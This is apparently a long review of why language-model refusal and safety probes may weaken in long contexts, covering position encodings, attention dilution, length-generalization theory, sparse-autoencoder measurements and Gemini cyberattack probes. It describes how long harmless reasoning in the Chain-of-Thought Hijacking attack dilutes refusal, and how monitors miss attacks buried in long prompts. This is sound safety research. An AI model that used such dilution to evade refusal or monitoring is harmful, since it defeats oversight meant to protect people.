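*Beyond Real* introduces RoPE++, which adds a second set of attention heads that rotate each query by an extra quarter turn. Together, the two sets cover all cosine and sine values once a pair has made half a turn in training, instead of a full one. In the worked example, this would reduce the number of incompletely covered pairs from 29 to 25 at 8,192 tokens and from 15 to 12 at 131,072.

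The measured gains are uneven. After training at 32K, the RULER score at 64K rose from 5.5 to 9.0 in a model with 376 million parameters, but only from 10.4 to 10.9 in one with 776 million. RoPE++ also has to be used from the start of pretraining, so it can't fix an existing model.

Huo and Li (2026), in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, object to interpolation in general. They argue that any scheme that gives every token its own number eventually runs out of numbers the model saw in training. Their small model cycles through 256 positions in its sliding-window layers and has no position encoding in its full-attention layers. After training on 768-token texts, it picked out a hidden five-digit key at 16K tokens with 99 to 100% accuracy. The same architecture with ordinary RoPE in the sliding-window layers was near chance.

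SmolLM3 already has something similar, since a quarter of its layers don't use RoPE. In those layers, a harmful request doesn't produce a rotation angle that was unseen in training, however far away it is.

The table compares the repairs for a 16-fold extension from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. The entries follow from the formulas, and nobody has tested them on refusal.

| Repair | Request 50 tokens before the decision token | Request 100,000 tokens before it |
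|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | All pairs turn 16 times less than before | Angles equal those of 6,250 tokens before the repair |
| YaRN | Fastest pairs unchanged, slow pairs turn less | Slow pairs within the original range, with content matching altered |
| Jet-Long | No change | Angles of about 6,250 tokens, with less precise positions |
| DroPE | No rotation | No rotation |
| RoPE++ | Usual angles, plus a second set of heads | Somewhat fewer unfamiliar values |

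### The main prediction

When a harmful request comes at the very end of a long document, it is as close to the decision token as in a short chat. The relative angle between them is therefore the same for each pair of dimensions, and the same query and key produce the same attention score. Based on rotary encoding alone, we would expect little loss of refusal, however long the document is. Refusal may weaken if the request comes before the document.

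The prediction holds only within the model's working range. Beyond it, very large attention scores from distant tokens can disrupt attention even between nearby tokens, as in Chen and colleagues' example of a question at position 3,000. An unchanged score also doesn't guarantee an unchanged attention weight, because a longer text has more tokens sharing the attention.

A harmful request at the start of a long context does not necessarily cause refusal to fail. Tokens just after the request can attend to it at short range, and later tokens can relay the information in steps no longer than the distances seen in training. Layers with sliding-window attention must use such a relay to carry information beyond the window. The rotary account therefore makes a firmer prediction for a request at the end than for one at the start. If refusal weakens just as much when the request comes last, the rotary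 distance to the request is not the main cause.

Some refusals also depend on instructions that a developer puts at the start of the context, such as a rule against giving medical advice. The distance from the decision token to that rule grows with the length of the document, even if the user's request comes last. A test of the prediction should use requests that the model refuses without such instructions.

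### How absolute position leaks in

A model with RoPE picks up traces of absolute position, although the argument so far assumes that it has access only to distances between tokens. A decision token at position 100,000 could therefore differ from one at position 100, even if the request is right beside it in both cases.

One leak comes from the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* derives it from the softmax. Let f(i − j) be the score between a query at position i and a key at position j, and suppose that it depends on distance alone. The attention weight is then

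weight(i, j) = exp(f(i − j)) / [exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))]

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator has i + 1 terms, so the weight also depends on the query's position in the text. If distant tokens contribute very little, the denominator levels off as i grows, and the weight depends less on position.

The other way position information leaks is through the residual stream. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activations are the same whatever text follows. Later tokens attend to it and pick up a signal that varies with position.

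The study measured how much of the variance in attention scores absolute position explains beyond what distance explains. In the most affected head of each model, this was 5% in Llama 3.2 1B, 11% in Qwen 2.5 3B and 24% in Mistral 7B. Nearly all of the effect was in the first 25 tokens, which suggests that the leak would hardly distinguish position 50,000 from position 60,000. But the experiment used texts of only 256 tokens, so it cannot rule out a slower drift over tens of thousands of tokens.

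*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* found a stronger trace of position in the activations, over a longer range. It averaged the activations at each position across 32,000 texts to get a vector for that position. In versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, only about the first four tokens had distinct positional vectors after the first layer, but by the seventh layer the vectors differed across the whole 2,048-token window.

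Those first tokens act as anchors for the rest. Removing the position-specific part of their vectors from attention raised the RoPE version's perplexity from 6 to over 1,000, while removing it from the next 250 or so tokens had almost no effect. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since one measured attention scores and the other measured average activations.

The version of TinyLlama without position encoding is the best reason to take this leak seriously. It has no rotary angles, yet its perplexity also passed 1,000 at 4,096 tokens, and its positional vectors had moved outside their trained range. Position can therefore be out of distribution even in a model without RoPE.

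This result is hard to reconcile with DroPE's. Both recipes start from a model trained with RoPE, remove the rotation and continue training at the original length, but only the DroPE models still worked at twice that length, and it isn't clear why.

Such a drift could shift the refusal component at the decision token, so that later layers process it differently than they did in refusal training. Context extension limits how far the vectors move. In the TinyLlama study, doubling the RoPE version's window by rescaling stretched the positional vectors by a factor of 2.05 and kept them close to the original ones. A vector at position 100,000 in a 16-fold extension might then resemble the original one at about 6,000, a position covered by the model's overall training but still beyond refusal examples of a few hundred tokens.

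There are doubts about how much of this a model can use. *Round and Round We Go!* discusses a proof that a transformer could recover absolute position from the causal mask. The paper describes the proof as limited in practice because it relies on a theorem that sufficiently large networks can approximate any function.

Peng and colleagues describe a simpler way to get a token's position from RoPE itself. If a pair of dimensions never completes a full rotation during training, its angle is different at every distance. An attention head that compares the current token with the first one can therefore determine the current position from that angle.

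Many heads attend heavily to the first token, so the distance to it could affect refusal even when the request comes last. Suppose the first token takes 95% of a head's attention. If that token's score falls by 1, the share left for all other tokens rises from 5% to 12.5%, and if it rises by 1, their share falls to 1.9%. Either change would alter how much the head attends to a harmful request right next to the decision token.

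A position-skipping test could isolate this route if the gap in position numbers came directly after the first token, because the distance from the request to the decision token would stay the same. Renumbering tokens cannot test the leak through the causal mask, because that leak depends on how many tokens there are, not on their position numbers.

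## Theory of attention and length generalization

Attention dilution doesn't depend on unfamiliar token distances, so fixing the rotary angles alone can't prevent it. The attention a harmful passage loses depends on how much other text there is and how far the passage's attention scores exceed those of that text.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a context contains m harmful tokens and N filler tokens. In one attention head, all the filler tokens get the same score from the decision token, and each harmful token scores higher by Δ. The softmax gives every token a weight proportional to the exponential of its score, so the harmful tokens together receive

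share = m·e^Δ / (m·e^Δ + N)

At Δ = 4, one harmful token counts as much as 55 filler tokens. The table shows how adding filler affects 20 harmful tokens.

| Filler tokens | Share at Δ = 4 | Share at Δ = 8 | Δ needed for a 52% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 98% | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 86% | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 37% | 8.6 |

Each tenfold increase in filler raises the required margin by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the margin must grow with the logarithm of the context length to guarantee a fixed share of attention against the worst possible filler.

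Real filler tokens vary in score, and a few that score almost as high as the harmful tokens can cause most of the drop in the harmful tokens' share of attention. At Δ = 8 with 10,000 filler tokens, raising 100 of them to the harmful tokens' score cuts that share from 86% to 16%. A news report about a crime might have this effect in a head that responds to harmful words.

A smaller share of attention doesn't necessarily change the model's answer, since a weak signal may be enough for later layers. But in guardrail models, the lower detection rates that *LongGuard* reported came with less attention to unsafe text and a smaller score margin for the "unsafe" label.

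### Why softmax attention loses sharpness

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that dilution eventually affects every attention head that covers the whole text. Because a model has a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, its attention scores stay within a fixed range. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most s, no token's weight in a text of n tokens can exceed e^s/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

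The context length at which this matters depends on the spread s. Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code and found an average spread of 5.69 across its heads. At that spread, no single token can receive 1% of the attention in a context longer than about 30,000 tokens. But the widest spread in any head was 14.78, which would allow a token to receive 1% in contexts of up to about 260 million tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a refusal head must fail within today's context windows, though the head would have to be one of the sharper ones to avoid the problem.

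They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Sharpening the attention whenever it became too spread out raised accuracy at 16,384 items only to 14.0%.

In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) found a reason why sharpening may help so little. He trained networks on the same task and then gave all the attention to the highest-scoring item, which removes dilution. Accuracy at 4,096 items was only 36.3%. The learned scores contained errors of a few thousandths of the full range, which were harmless among 16 items but enough to put thousands of items in the wrong order. In a long text, an attention head that detects harmful words could likewise select the wrong passage, however sharp its attention.

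Where the attention scores are accurate, developers can counter dilution by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with context length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified model that the right factor is the logarithm of the context length. With a smaller factor, all tokens collapse towards the same direction, and with a larger one, information stops passing between them.

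For a 16-fold extension, YaRN multiplies Δ by about 1.63. With Δ = 4, 20 harmful tokens receive 12% of the attention among 8,192 filler tokens. Among 131,072 filler tokens, they would receive 0.8% without the multiplier, but the multiplier raises Δ to 6.5 and their share to 9%. A weaker head, with Δ = 2, benefits less, and the share falls from 1.8% to 0.4% even with the multiplier.

The best factor also depends on the text. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that it depends on how many competing keys score close to the top, and can range from the square root of the logarithm to the square of the logarithm. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also ties it to the keys that best match the query. A factor that suits a cookbook may therefore be wrong for a crime novel, which has many more near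 matches for a harmful request.

### When a rule learned on short texts carries over

Even if attention stays sharp enough, training on short texts may not teach a rule that works on long ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes a conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that can be solved by a short program using only operations natural to a transformer. Researchers have proved a version of this, but they didn't establish how much training a given task needs. Other work makes more specific assumptions about the task, the position encoding or the outputs.

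Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* that a rule learned on short texts carries over to longer ones if the answer depends on a small, fixed number of tokens. In their model, k relevant tokens determine the answer, and the rest of the text is random tokens. The relevant tokens must lie within a fixed distance of one another and appear in varied places during training, and attention may use only relative positions. They also assume that some rule the model can learn works almost perfectly at every length. Under these conditions, they prove that when an idealized attention model is trained on short texts, its error on longer ones is at most the error of that near-perfect rule times a factor that depends on the two lengths.

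That factor exceeds 10^19 when training texts have 500 tokens, test texts have 50,000, and the relevant tokens are placed at random. With a factor that large, the guarantee is useful only if the best rule is essentially perfect. Dilution is a reason to doubt that such a rule exists for a real attention head.

The experiments are more encouraging. Golowich and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens to tell whether the sum of a few marked bits was odd or even. Models trained with up to 8 marked bits were nearly perfect at 500 tokens. Accuracy fell quickly when a test had more marked bits than any training example, even at lengths the model had trained on. On ordinary English text, a model trained on 64 tokens could use a 128-token context almost as well as a model trained at that length, and five of the earlier tokens provided most of the benefit.

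In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) compared position encodings by training a single attention head to copy the token a fixed number of places before the end of sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With RoPE, accuracy at copying the previous token fell gradually from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48. With a separate learned vector for each position, it dropped to about 7% beyond 16 tokens, close to the 5% expected from guessing.

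With RoPE, a head that prefers the right distance at 16 tokens still prefers it at 48. The vectors for later absolute positions, by contrast, receive no training, and the head keeps attending to positions it has memorized. Singh and colleagues attribute RoPE's gradual decline to dilution. They derive the target's weight in a text of L tokens as

weight = 1 / (1 + (L − 1)·r)

where r is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target. This is the share formula with one target token and r = e^(−Δ). A fitted version of this curve matched the measured weights well, with R² between 0.91 and 0.94. The analysis assumes that a component common to all tokens, whatever their content, produces the preference for a distance. In a larger model with two layers and four heads, RoPE kept 100% accuracy at 48 tokens on a similar task, while learned absolute positions fell to 37%.

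Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* that length generalization also depends on the range of possible outputs. They trained transformers on sequences of up to 10 binary digits and tested them on up to 50. Models without position encoding could still predict the mean of the digits, which always lies between 0 and 1. No model could reliably predict the length of the sequence, because the correct answer for every longer sequence had never occurred in training. They prove that the error grows with the square of the extra length in the length task but stays bounded in the mean task.

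One study of language models measured misalignment, which is how much next-token predictions differ when a text is cut to two different lengths with the same ending. Under some assumptions about the model, misalignment and training loss together give an upper limit on the error at longer lengths, and misalignment counts for more in this limit as the text grows. Across seven models, misalignment had a correlation of 0.85 with log perplexity at 16,000 tokens, compared with 0.62 for training loss. Seven models is a small sample, and the study does not claim that the correlation is causal.

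Adding a penalty for misalignment to fine-tuning raised the score on LongBench-E, a set of long-text tasks, from 24.7 to 26.6. However, such a penalty could make a model less safe, because it rewards the model for making the same prediction when the earliest tokens are missing, which is wrong if those tokens contain a harmful request. In a question-answering test at 16,000 tokens, accuracy on facts at the very start fell only from 75% to 73%, but the study did not test refusals.

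### How long the training examples must be

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) examine whether longer training examples remove a failure or only shift it to longer texts. They prove for small transformers that a rule learned up to some finite length holds approximately at every greater length, provided that a short text can reproduce the statistics the model extracts from a long one. For example, if the answer depends on the proportions of different tokens, a short text with similar proportions is enough. In their experiments, the error levelled off as the test texts grew. Training on longer texts lowered that level, so it reduced the failure at all lengths.

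This result holds only if short and long texts resemble each other. Izzo and colleagues point out that no training length is sufficient if long texts contain tokens that never occur in short ones. Their one-layer analysis also multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the length to correct for dilution. Without this correction, training on longer examples might only shift the failure to greater lengths.

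*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) considers both the number and the length of training examples. Below a threshold length that depends on the task, a wrong rule can fit every possible training example, so adding more examples of that length doesn't guarantee success on longer ones. Just above the threshold, few of the examples are informative, and making them longer is far more efficient than adding more. With a two-symbol alphabet and a threshold of 10 tokens, doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts the required number of examples at least 512-fold. With enough examples, the error stays bounded at every greater length.

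Their proofs cover transformers without position encoding and give no realistic threshold for a language model. But in their experiments on small transformers, more complex rules needed longer training examples, as the theory predicts.

### Predictions for refusal

None of these theories has been tested on refusal, so applying them to it is inference.

An explicit harmful request is the favourable case for length generalization, because a few neighbouring words are enough to identify it, however long the document is. The model also has the same two options at any length, to refuse or comply. On the sparsity account, refusal should carry over to long texts but weaken gradually from dilution. The result from Singh and colleagues supports this for a request at the end of the text, but not for one at the start, which is farther from the end than any request in refusal training.

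Ordinary safety data may not meet the conditions of Golowich and colleagues' theorem, which requires the relevant tokens to appear in varied places among irrelevant text. A typical refusal example contains little besides the request. A model could fit such data by learning to refuse when the whole message seems harmful, but that rule would fail when the request is a small part of a long document. If long training examples almost never end in a refusal, the model may also learn to answer when the input is long.

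The outlook is worse when harmful intent has to be pieced together from scattered parts. Mohsenvand distinguishes a lookup, in which a model can score each item separately, from a join, in which an item matters only in combination with another. In the card game SET, his example, scoring cards one at a time cannot reliably identify the two that complete a set with a third. Similarly, a head that scores passages one at a time has no basis for picking out an instruction that is dangerous only when combined with another one 20,000 tokens away.

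The sparsity account predicts that models will miss harmful intent scattered across a text, even a short one, if refusal training used mostly self-contained requests. In the experiments with marked bits, models failed when there were more relevant tokens than in training, regardless of length. Spreading the parts out also violates the assumption that relevant tokens lie close together. A long-context test of scattered intent therefore needs a control with the same parts in a short text, because a failure could be unrelated to length.

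Written reasoning could help by bringing the parts of a scattered request together, so that the model performs several lookups instead of one join. When Golowich and colleagues let a model write down intermediate results, it generalized better if each written step depended on fewer input tokens. But Bansal and colleagues prove that a reasoning token can draw on a buried passage only in proportion to the attention it gives that passage, unless an earlier reasoning token has already found it. In their tests on Qwen3 models, reasoning improved the detection of bugs in short stretches of code but hardly helped in long ones. By analogy, reasoning should help a model refuse scattered requests at moderate lengths, but this benefit should fade as longer contexts dilute attention to the parts.

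If models need longer training examples to learn more complex rules, they need longer safety examples to refuse requests with scattered intent than to refuse explicit ones. Putting explicit requests into long documents would then improve refusal of such requests but help little when intent is scattered.

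## Measurements of learned features at later positions

A model can refuse a harmful request on page 200 only if its activations there still represent the harm in a form that later layers can use. Several groups have tested whether features learned on short texts, mostly ones other than refusal, are still readable at later positions.

### Sparse autoencoders on longer texts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few active features, and its reconstruction error measures the difference between the activation and that sum. If the error rises at later positions, the activations there contain something that the learned features don't capture.

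The standard measurements are from *Llama Scope* (2024), in which He, Shu and colleagues trained 256 SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, cutting every document to 1,024 tokens. They then ran the SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and an average of 55 features were active instead of 50. The decline in the SAEs' performance levelled off at around 8,192 tokens.

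These SAEs weren't trained on positions past 1,024, but Llama 3's main pretraining had covered them. The result shows that features learned on short texts still describe most of what the model represents at eight times that length. It doesn't test positions the model itself wasn't trained on. The long documents also came from a different collection than the training texts, so some of the 12% may be due to content rather than position.

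Two other groups measured error by position, but only in short texts. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used Gemma 2 9B and texts of 1,024 tokens. In the residual stream, the error rose quickly over the first few tokens and then gradually levelled off. In the attention layers' output, it was almost flat after 100 tokens. In the multilayer perceptrons' output, it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly, perhaps because these networks mostly process local patterns and need little earlier text.

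In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao et al. (2024) found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct, even in contexts of only 64 tokens. They suggest that the residual stream holds more features at later positions. Their SAEs use a fixed number of features for every token, so any additional features would add to the reconstruction error.

Some features also track position itself. Of the features Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, the two most frequently active were one that activates more strongly later in the context and one that activates more strongly earlier. Such features are less surprising in GPT-2 than they would be in a model with RoPE, because GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to its input.

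### Do later positions hold more features?

If later activations do contain more features, that would support the interference explanation, in which overlaps between features add noise to the refusal component. But the increase in Llama is small. If active features are about equally strong and overlap with the refusal direction at random, the noise grows with the square root of their number, so going from 50 to 55 features increases it by about 5%. That seems too little to stop a model from refusing.

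This estimate counts only features that the SAE learned, so it misses any new features at later positions. It is also averaged over ordinary documents, where refusal features are active so rarely that losing them altogether would barely change the error.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured the growth in another way. They took the activations at a fixed position across many texts and estimated their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary. In two pretrained models, the dimension increased steadily with position, while it stayed nearly constant in artificial data built to have the same statistics at every position.

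They interpret the intrinsic dimension as an approximate count of the concepts needed to explain the activations. However, the dimension describes a collection of texts. Texts have more ways to differ after 500 tokens than after five, so the dimension could grow even if each activation contained no more features than before. The measurement is consistent with interference but doesn't establish it.

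Lubana and colleagues also identify a problem with using SAEs to track a refusal feature through a long text. Standard SAEs assume that the number of active features doesn't depend on position. If an SAE has low error but can use no more features than the local dimension of the activations, it can represent two almost identical activations with different sets of features. A refusal feature could therefore disappear from the SAE's output at token 50,000 even though the model's activation has hardly changed. Projecting the activation onto the refusal direction avoids this problem.

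Much of the activation at a late position carries over from earlier text. In the same study, the activations of the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE that uses this by keeping a running state of earlier features and adding only about 20 active features per token. The state accumulates many non-zero entries, but most are weak remnants of earlier features and contribute little to the reconstruction. This is weak evidence against strong interference, because it suggests that a model can carry context forward without many strong features active at once.

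### Features averaged over whole documents

More recent work has gone past 8,192 tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's average activation across each chat turn instead of its activations on single tokens. They then applied the SAEs to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as a typical training turn.

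The features still matched the content of long documents. A 26,920-token investment document activated features for stock advice, macroeconomics and index funds, and a 30,023-token research paper activated features for computer graphics and deep learning. These are individual examples, and a document's topic is easy to detect because nearly every page provides evidence of it.

A single harmful request in a long document is a harder case. Averaging handles it badly because it preserves what is spread throughout a text but can lose distinctive details that the maximum would keep. Der and colleagues gave a judge model descriptions of the active features and asked it to pick the matching text out of ten. It chose correctly 73.9% of the time with features averaged over the turn, and 95.0% of the time with ordinary token features ranked by their highest activation. But the averaged features described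 the turn as a whole more completely, winning 87.9% of comparisons on that measure.

In one 14-turn conversation, the assistant went from refusing to complying and finally to producing repetitive text. Researchers traced the last output back through the model's features and found that a feature for jailbreak prompts contributed heavily to it. This feature drew on features for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns, so information about the attack evidently still influenced the model after the refusals had stopped. However, the evidence comes from only one conversation, and the researchers selected the relevant part of the feature graph by hand.

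### Probes for cyberattack requests in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues' January 2026 study of Gemini probes tested far longer texts. Google DeepMind wanted probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash computes anyway. Each probe reads the activations from a layer halfway through the model, scores every token, and combines these scores into one for the prompt. It flags the prompt if the combined score exceeds a threshold.

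The short attack examples used for training each had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To build long test prompts, the researchers combined short requests with public code repositories until the prompts approached Gemini's limit of about one million tokens. The benign prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The researchers discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appeared in the short training data.

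### How the probes combine token scores

The simplest rule, mean pooling, averages the scores s of all n tokens:

prompt score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose a request contains 50 tokens that each score 10, and all other tokens score zero. The average score is 5 in a 100-token prompt but 0.0006 in a 900,000-token prompt.

Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The probe learns to score each token's relevance and converts the scores into weights with a softmax, as an attention head does. This delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each of the 50 harmful tokens scores 8 points higher than the rest, together they receive 97% of the weight among 5,000 other tokens and 14% among 900,000.

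Maximum pooling, which the researchers call MultiMax, keeps only the highest token score. The probe does this for several heads, each of which scores tokens differently, and adds the results. Extra text can raise a maximum but not lower it. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold by chance, a 1,000-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

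Under the rolling-window rule, the probe computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Text outside the window can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single stray token usually has less influence than it would on a plain maximum. The rule adapts the maximum of rolling means, which *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced for probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

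An older rule computes a moving average along the text, weighting the newest token and the previous average equally. The prompt's score is the highest value this average reaches.

| Rule for combining token scores | Long attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in testing | 0.0% | 43.97% |
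| Maximum in training and testing | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| The same with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window (the probe selected for further tests) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Mean and attention pooling fail specifically on long prompts. The mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks, the attention probe 9.98%, and the rolling-window probe 8.58%. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, where training and test data came from the same source, attention was among the best pooling rules.

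False alarms cancel much of the benefit of some rules. The 20-head maximum probe caught every long attack but flagged four out of five benign long prompts, which makes it useless as a monitor. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data that contained no long prompts, and they gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks because benign requests vastly outnumber attacks in real traffic.

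The selected probe's 3.03% depends on that choice. An earlier version of the analysis weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts fifty times as heavily as missed attacks. With the resulting thresholds, the rolling-window probe missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of benign long prompts. Attention pooling missed 92.21% of the long attacks and mean pooling missed all of them, so the ranking of the three rules did not change.

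### The local signal and its aggregation

The first two rows of the table give the most informative comparison. Both probes learn a single direction from short prompts in the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores at test time. The probe that uses the mean missed nearly every long attack, while the one that uses the moving average and maximum caught more than 98% of them but raised many more false alarms. The harmful tokens must therefore still have scored highly along a direction learned from short prompts, and the first probe missed the attacks because averaging diluted those scores.

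The two probes trained with attention pooling support the same conclusion. Replacing the softmax with a maximum at test time reduced missed attacks from 87.88% to zero, but it also raised false alarms to 43.97%, so part of the reduction came from flagging far more prompts of all kinds. The rolling-window probe is better evidence because it caught 97% of long attacks while flagging only about 1% of benign prompts.

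When a request is at the start of a prompt, the feature is guaranteed to survive there, because later text can't alter the activations at the request. Measurements are more informative when the request comes after most or all of the code, because its activations could then differ from those in a short prompt.

The main results give a single miss rate for all three placements, so the rate for later placements can only be estimated. The reported percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the rolling-window probe missed seven. If the placements were equally common, about 154 requests came at the end or before the last repository. Even if all seven misses were in this group, the probe caught 95% of the group's requests. On this estimate, a feature learned in prompts of under 10,000 tokens was still readable in most cases after hundreds of thousands of tokens of other text.

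This is evidence against a general breakdown of features at late positions, at least in Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also limits how much interference can matter, because strong noise would have made late requests hard to distinguish from the surrounding code. But the test can't show whether the scores weakened, since a score can fall considerably and still exceed the threshold.

### Training the probe on long prompts

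Training on long prompts almost completely fixed the attention-pooling probe, which then missed 1.34% of long attacks. A softmax can therefore pick out a short request among a million tokens if training concentrates its weights enough. But the activations for so many long prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory, and moving them in and out raised the cost of training 22-fold. The rolling-window probe achieved similar accuracy without any long training prompts.

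The difference between 1.34% and 3.03% may not be meaningful. The other probes' miss rates are all multiples of 1/231, but the long-trained probe's 1.34% isn't. It matches 23 out of 1,718, and the long-attack test set had 1,718 requests before the researchers removed those that overlapped with the training data. If they tested the long-trained probe on that larger set, its test was easier than the others'.

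The researchers also tested this probe at about the length of its longest training prompts. The result shows that training on long prompts can fix a failure at the lengths covered, but not whether the fix extends to longer prompts. Because of how the softmax is calculated, dilution would probably return in much longer prompts unless the learned weights were sharper than the training lengths required. Rules based on a maximum have the opposite weakness, because longer prompts give them more chances to raise a false alarm.

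An automated search with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, also arrived at a rule based on maxima. Its final probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of benign long prompts. It is less clear that this probe generalized from short data, because the search used some long prompts to choose between candidate designs.

### From probes to refusals

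These probes detect cyberattack requests, but nobody has shown that the same features cause Gemini to refuse. The probes may partly detect the topic of hacking. The benign long prompts contained ordinary coding requests but no legitimate security questions, so a probe could have done well by flagging any mention of attacks. The short prompts did include legitimate security questions, and the selected probe wrongly flagged 6.71% of them.

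A direction can also remain readable while its meaning changes. Lampinen and colleagues found that conversations can reverse the direction for factual statements, and that these reversals were generally consistent across many layers, so reading another layer is unlikely to avoid the problem. A code repository seems less likely to cause such a reversal than a conversation that prompts the model to adopt a different view of the facts, but the Gemini study didn't test long conversations of that kind.

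Whole models can also miss a harmful request in a long prompt. For comparison, Kramár and colleagues instructed three Gemini models to classify the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of long attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%, both slightly lower than their rates on short attacks. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41% of long attacks but 11.37% of short ones. The instruction came before the long text, so Flash Lite may have failed to follow it as well as failed to detect the harmful request.

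To refuse, the model must also bring information about the request to the decision token through attention, a step that the best probes skip. A probe that takes a maximum can pick out a few tokens among 900,000, however long the rest of the text is, but that text can dilute the model's attention as it does the attention-pooled probe's. The model has many more heads and layers than that probe, and long-context training may have sharpened some of them. Even so, the refusal component at the decision token can fall while the features at the request remain intact.

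## Measurements of the refusal signal in long reasoning and deep in a response

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* tracked the refusal component in Qwen3-14B over 1,000 to 47,000 tokens of harmless reasoning. This is the most direct measurement of whether information about a harmful request reaches the point where a model decides what to write. The model wrote the reasoning itself, so the measurements were also taken deep in a response, where refusal training gives models little practice even in short chats.

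### The refusal component during long reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In this study, each prompt contained a puzzle followed by a request, and the model wrote about 47,000 tokens of reasoning on the puzzle. The researchers cut tokens from the middle of the reasoning to make five shorter versions, the shortest about 1,000 tokens long. They recorded the refusal component at the last token of each version.

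They had computed the refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, as Arditi and colleagues did, and checked that it controls refusal. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

In the long texts, the component stayed near zero in the early layers and became pronounced only after about layer 15 of 40. For harmful requests, it fell as the reasoning got longer, mainly in the late layers, while for harmless requests it barely changed. The trend was similar but weaker in GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

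Cutting from the middle was a good choice because a projection depends heavily on the token where one measures it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) measured the projection onto a harm direction at the start of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to harmful requests. It was 2.80 normally and −0.82 when the answer had to begin by announcing a fun fact. Every version of the reasoning in the Qwen3-14B experiment ended with the same words, so different wording at the measured token can't explain the decline.

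A pilot experiment measured the behaviour of another model, s1-32B. The model complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% with its usual reasoning, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. The prompt and the content of the reasoning changed along with the length, so the pilot only suggests that length matters.

The full attack, which induces long harmless reasoning before the answer, got harmful answers from four commercial 2025 models on 94–100% of requests. An automated search had adjusted each prompt, so these rates don't isolate the effect of length either. In GPT-5-mini, the success rate on 50 requests showed no clear trend with reasoning effort, at 72% for minimal, 76% for low and 68% for high. Effort settings may not track the actual length of the reasoning, though.

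### How far dilution explains the decline

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* attributes the decline to dilution. Its main evidence is an attention ratio, computed for each head from the last token of the response:

attention ratio = attention to the harmful request ÷ attention to the puzzle prompt

The average ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, mostly because of layers 15 to 35. The researchers didn't compute the ratio for longer reasoning, so these results cover less than a tenth of the range over which they measured the refusal component.

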